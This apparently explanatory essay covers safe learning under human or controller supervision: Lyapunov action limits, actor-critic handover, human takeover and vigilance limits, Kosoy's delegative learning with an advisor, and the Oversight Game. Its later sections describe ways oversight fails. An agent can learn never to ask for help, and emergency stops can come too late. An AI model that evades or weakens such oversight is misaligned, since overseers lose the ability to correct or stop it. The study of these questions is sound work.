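Suppose the Lyapunov function is the size of the deviation, and the learner may take only actions that reduce it by at least 0.1. At a deviation of 0.5, the action must lie between −1 and −0.6. At 0.8, it must lie between −1 and −0.9, so the learner has less freedom the closer it is to letting the pole fall. From 0.5, the deviation falls to 0.1 or less within four steps, whichever permitted actions the learner tries.

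The restriction also makes blending safe in this example. If the supervisor and the actor both propose actions within the permitted range, their average lies between the two and is therefore permitted as well. The same holds whenever actions have a linear effect and the Lyapunov function is bowl-shaped. The two controllers for x and y share no such function, which is why their average fails even though each works alone.

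Finding a suitable function can be difficult. Distance to the goal would not work for Rosenstein's ship, which at first drifts away from the goal whatever its heading. The designer could instead use the time the supervisor would need to finish the voyage alone, which is 1,111 seconds at the start. If every 25-second decision had to lower this time by at least 20 seconds, the ship would arrive within 56 decisions, or 1,400 seconds.

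To apply that rule, however, the program must predict where each heading leads and how long the supervisor would take from there. This requires an accurate model, and a main attraction of reinforcement learning is that it can work without one. Cheng and colleagues also object that existing Lyapunov-based methods either do not address reward maximisation or restrict exploration too much.

### Familiarity and competence

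Under Rosenstein and Barto's visit-counting rule, a near miss raises k as much as a clean passage. On the real arm, handing over control too early led only to some extra effort, but a machine that has to keep its balance could fall over.

Counting visits is especially weak evidence about rare accidents. Even if none of the ship's 51 or so trials before full autonomy ended in an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 5.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the real arm, which needed only about ten trials, the figure is 26 per cent. Most of those trials also tested a blend, so they are even weaker evidence about the actor alone.

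A designer could instead raise k only where the actor's action is close to the supervisor's, which is easy to measure because both actions are available at every step. This rule would keep the actor safe by keeping its behavior close to the supervisor's. But an actor that had discovered the fast route across the current would seem incompetent by this measure, because its headings would differ from the supervisor's.

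Testing the actor alone, at k = 1, avoids this problem if failures are harmless, for instance in simulation. The safety of the handover then depends on how well the simulation matches the real machine.

### Whether a person can step in

A person who lowers k returns control to the supervisor, which helps only if the supervisor can still recover. In the falling pole example, if the actor does nothing, a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6. The supervisor can still bring the pole back at 0.8 but not at 1.6, because the deviation doubles at each step and the supervisor can subtract only 1. The person therefore has three steps to notice a deviation that still looks small.

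Research on cars suggests roughly how long people need to take over. *Takeover time* is the interval between a car's request for help and the start of manual driving. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* treats it as the minimum time a car must allow. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds. In its tests with two real cars, however, the request came only 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did.

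A joint of Rosenstein and Barto's simulated arm can turn 78 degrees in 2.72 seconds. A person supervising the ship has longer to think, but the ship holds each heading for 25 seconds, so it may sail another 250 metres through the water before a change in k has any effect.

Those drivers at least received a warning, but a person watching an actor-critic may have to notice the problem without one. In the driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised a car that steered itself than when they drove manually.

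People also miss more targets the longer they keep watch, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research that began in 1948. In one early experiment, their responses slowed too during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the *out-of-the-loop* problem, in which people who passively supervise a machine that rarely fails may struggle to understand a failure and choose the right response.

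*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of automation in simulated air traffic control. The 204 participants had to stop aircraft from coming too close to one another. For half of them, the system highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to the person. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, which the participants had to deal with themselves.

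Participants with the more automated version took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. In both groups, people caught fewer of the conflicts the system missed when they had reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual. People caught more of them when they trusted the system more than usual, although an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues had linked rising trust to slower responses.

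These participants faced a failure about every 15 minutes. A well-trained actor would fail less often, so the person watching it would have less practice and more reason to look away. A human observer is therefore likely to provide less protection as the actor improves, which is also when k is highest. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a system could adapt when its operator is tired or overloaded. A supervised actor-critic could do this by lowering k, provided that the supervisor is a controller and the tired person does not have to steer.

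### Letting the learner ask

If nobody can watch all the time, the learner could decide when to hand over control, as in Clouse's ASK FOR HELP. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a performance guarantee for such a learner in environments with *traps*, which are mistakes it can never recover from.

In her simplest example, the learner gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action A, but taking B once leaves it with 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot reliably avoid the trap, and it cannot experiment because a wrong try is permanent. Most earlier guarantees assume that there are no traps or that the learner can start again after each episode, and neither assumption suits a spacecraft or an operation on a patient.

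Kosoy therefore lets the learner hand individual decisions to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. She calls the advisor *sane* if, in every state, it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least a small probability, say 1 per cent, of taking the best long-term action.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then works as follows:

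1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best course of action under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions.
3. If any remaining hypothesis rules the action out for the advisor, the learner asks the advisor to act.
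4. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. After a fixed number of steps, it picks a hypothesis again.

In the example with A and B, suppose the learner knows that the advisor always takes the safe action, but not which action that is. The learner plans to take A, but the advisor would never take A if B were the safe action, so the learner asks the advisor. No safe experiment could have settled the question. The advisor takes A, which rules out B as the safe action, and the learner can continue alone after this one request.

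The learner may end up performing much better than its advisor. An advisor might choose the best action 1 per cent of the time and harmless but useless actions otherwise. It still shows the learner which actions are safe, and the learner can then choose the best one every time. If the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on its average loss falls to a tenth, while her bound on the number of requests to the advisor rises only tenfold.

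The proof assumes that the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite and that one of the hypotheses is true. Increasing the number of hypotheses from 10 to 100 makes the bound on the loss more than 30 times larger. The learner may still discard the true hypothesis when it looks improbable and then enter a trap.

Much of the criticism concerns the advisor. In an online discussion, a reader asked how anyone could find an advisor who never takes a catastrophic action when the learner understands the world better than the advisor does. People may act sensibly on their own but not when they take over a plan an advanced AI has begun. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors cannot safely continue the work.

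Kosoy agreed this was a real problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary explaining their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. The learner takes only actions the advisor might take, so it would have to keep a similar diary. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so the learner would not either.

The diary idea assumes that entries have no side effects, and an explanation that misled the advisor would have one. Kosoy offered the idea for analysis, not as a proved result. She also proposed weaker assumptions. One version of her method allows the advisor a small probability of causing lasting harm. Sanity could also be defined by the advisor's own beliefs about the world, so the learner does what is best as far as the advisor can tell. An advisor who underestimates a danger would then pass that mistake on to the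 learner.

The dependence on good human behaviour is hard to remove. A comment on the essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that another of Kosoy's schemes still requires people to give well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success.

### When more autonomy is harmless

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a trained AI agent that chooses how much oversight to accept. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers to a person ("ask"). At the same time, the person either lets it proceed ("trust") or checks it ("oversee"). The person can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the agent's original action goes ahead.

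Their main theorem gives a condition under which a switch from "ask" to "play" that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. It assumes that the expected total reward of each party has two parts:

agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the person's policy

person's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's policy.

Suppose the agent switches from "ask" to "play" in one state and gains 3 points. The person's policy has not changed, so the whole gain comes from the shared part, which also raises the person's value by 3. The person's separate part may change too, because it depends on the agent's policy. The *ask-burden* assumption is that this part does not fall when the agent asks less often, so the person gains at least 3. If the person valued being asked for its own sake and lost 5 points from that part, they would be 2 points worse off overall.

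Both conditions hold if the agent and the person have the same reward, but the theorem then adds little, since whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also cover rewards that differ slightly. If each party's reward stays within 0.01 of a common reward at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the person's total reward by at most 4 points.

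The shared-reward version was tested on a 15-by-15 grid. An agent first learned an efficient route to a goal, and then a quarter of the open squares became forbidden. Both parties lost 50 points if the agent entered one, and there were penalties of 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. The simulated person knew which squares were forbidden but not the way to the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. After training, the agent asked near forbidden squares, the person oversaw it there, and violations fell to zero. The new route was longer but still reached the goal.

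The early part of this experiment matters most for the argument about learning under watch, because violations were frequent while the two parties were still learning when to ask and when to oversee. Overman and Bayati accept that this learning needs a safe training environment, so their method does not keep performance acceptable throughout learning.

The game's rules also allow the two parties to settle into an unsafe outcome, in which the agent always plays and the person always trusts even if the agent keeps entering forbidden squares. Neither has a reason to change, because asking only subtracts 0.1 from the payoff when the person always trusts, and overseeing only subtracts 0.05 when the agent always plays. The best joint policy is safe when the penalty is large enough, but the convergence theorem that Overman and Bayati cite guarantees only an outcome in which neither party can do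 better by changing alone. In their experiment, the agent asked and the person oversaw often at first, which probably helped them avoid the unsafe outcome.

In Rosenstein and Barto's design, the person can lower k without waiting for a request for help from the actor. The Oversight Game takes that power away from the person, who relies instead on the agent's reward to make it ask for help.

### When the supervisor cannot judge the proposal

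Overman and Bayati consider the hardest case to be a *capability gap*, as when an amateur programmer relies on an AI that writes far better code. They argue that the person may still be able to enforce simple rules, such as a ban on deleting important files, without knowing whether the code is good.

Experiments suggest that people can find even finished work hard to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied considerably between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. A person who sets k by how confident they feel could therefore raise it in the wrong places.

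A feedback controller proposes its own action instead of judging the actor's, so its proposal remains useful however strange the actor's is. Limiting how far the actor may depart from the controller's action can keep a robot near its target. An office assistant or a programming agent often has no fallback except doing nothing. Overman and Bayati point out that doing nothing prevents disaster but also stops all progress, which may teach the agent not to ask.

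A person may also stop the agent too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act faster than people can follow, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. Before the agent takes such an action, the person has to either understand the proposal or refuse it.

Where mistakes are reversible, the person could rely on the actor's track record instead. The actor would need to complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and later tasks must resemble those in the record. The person must also recognise a failure when it happens, which the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often could not do.
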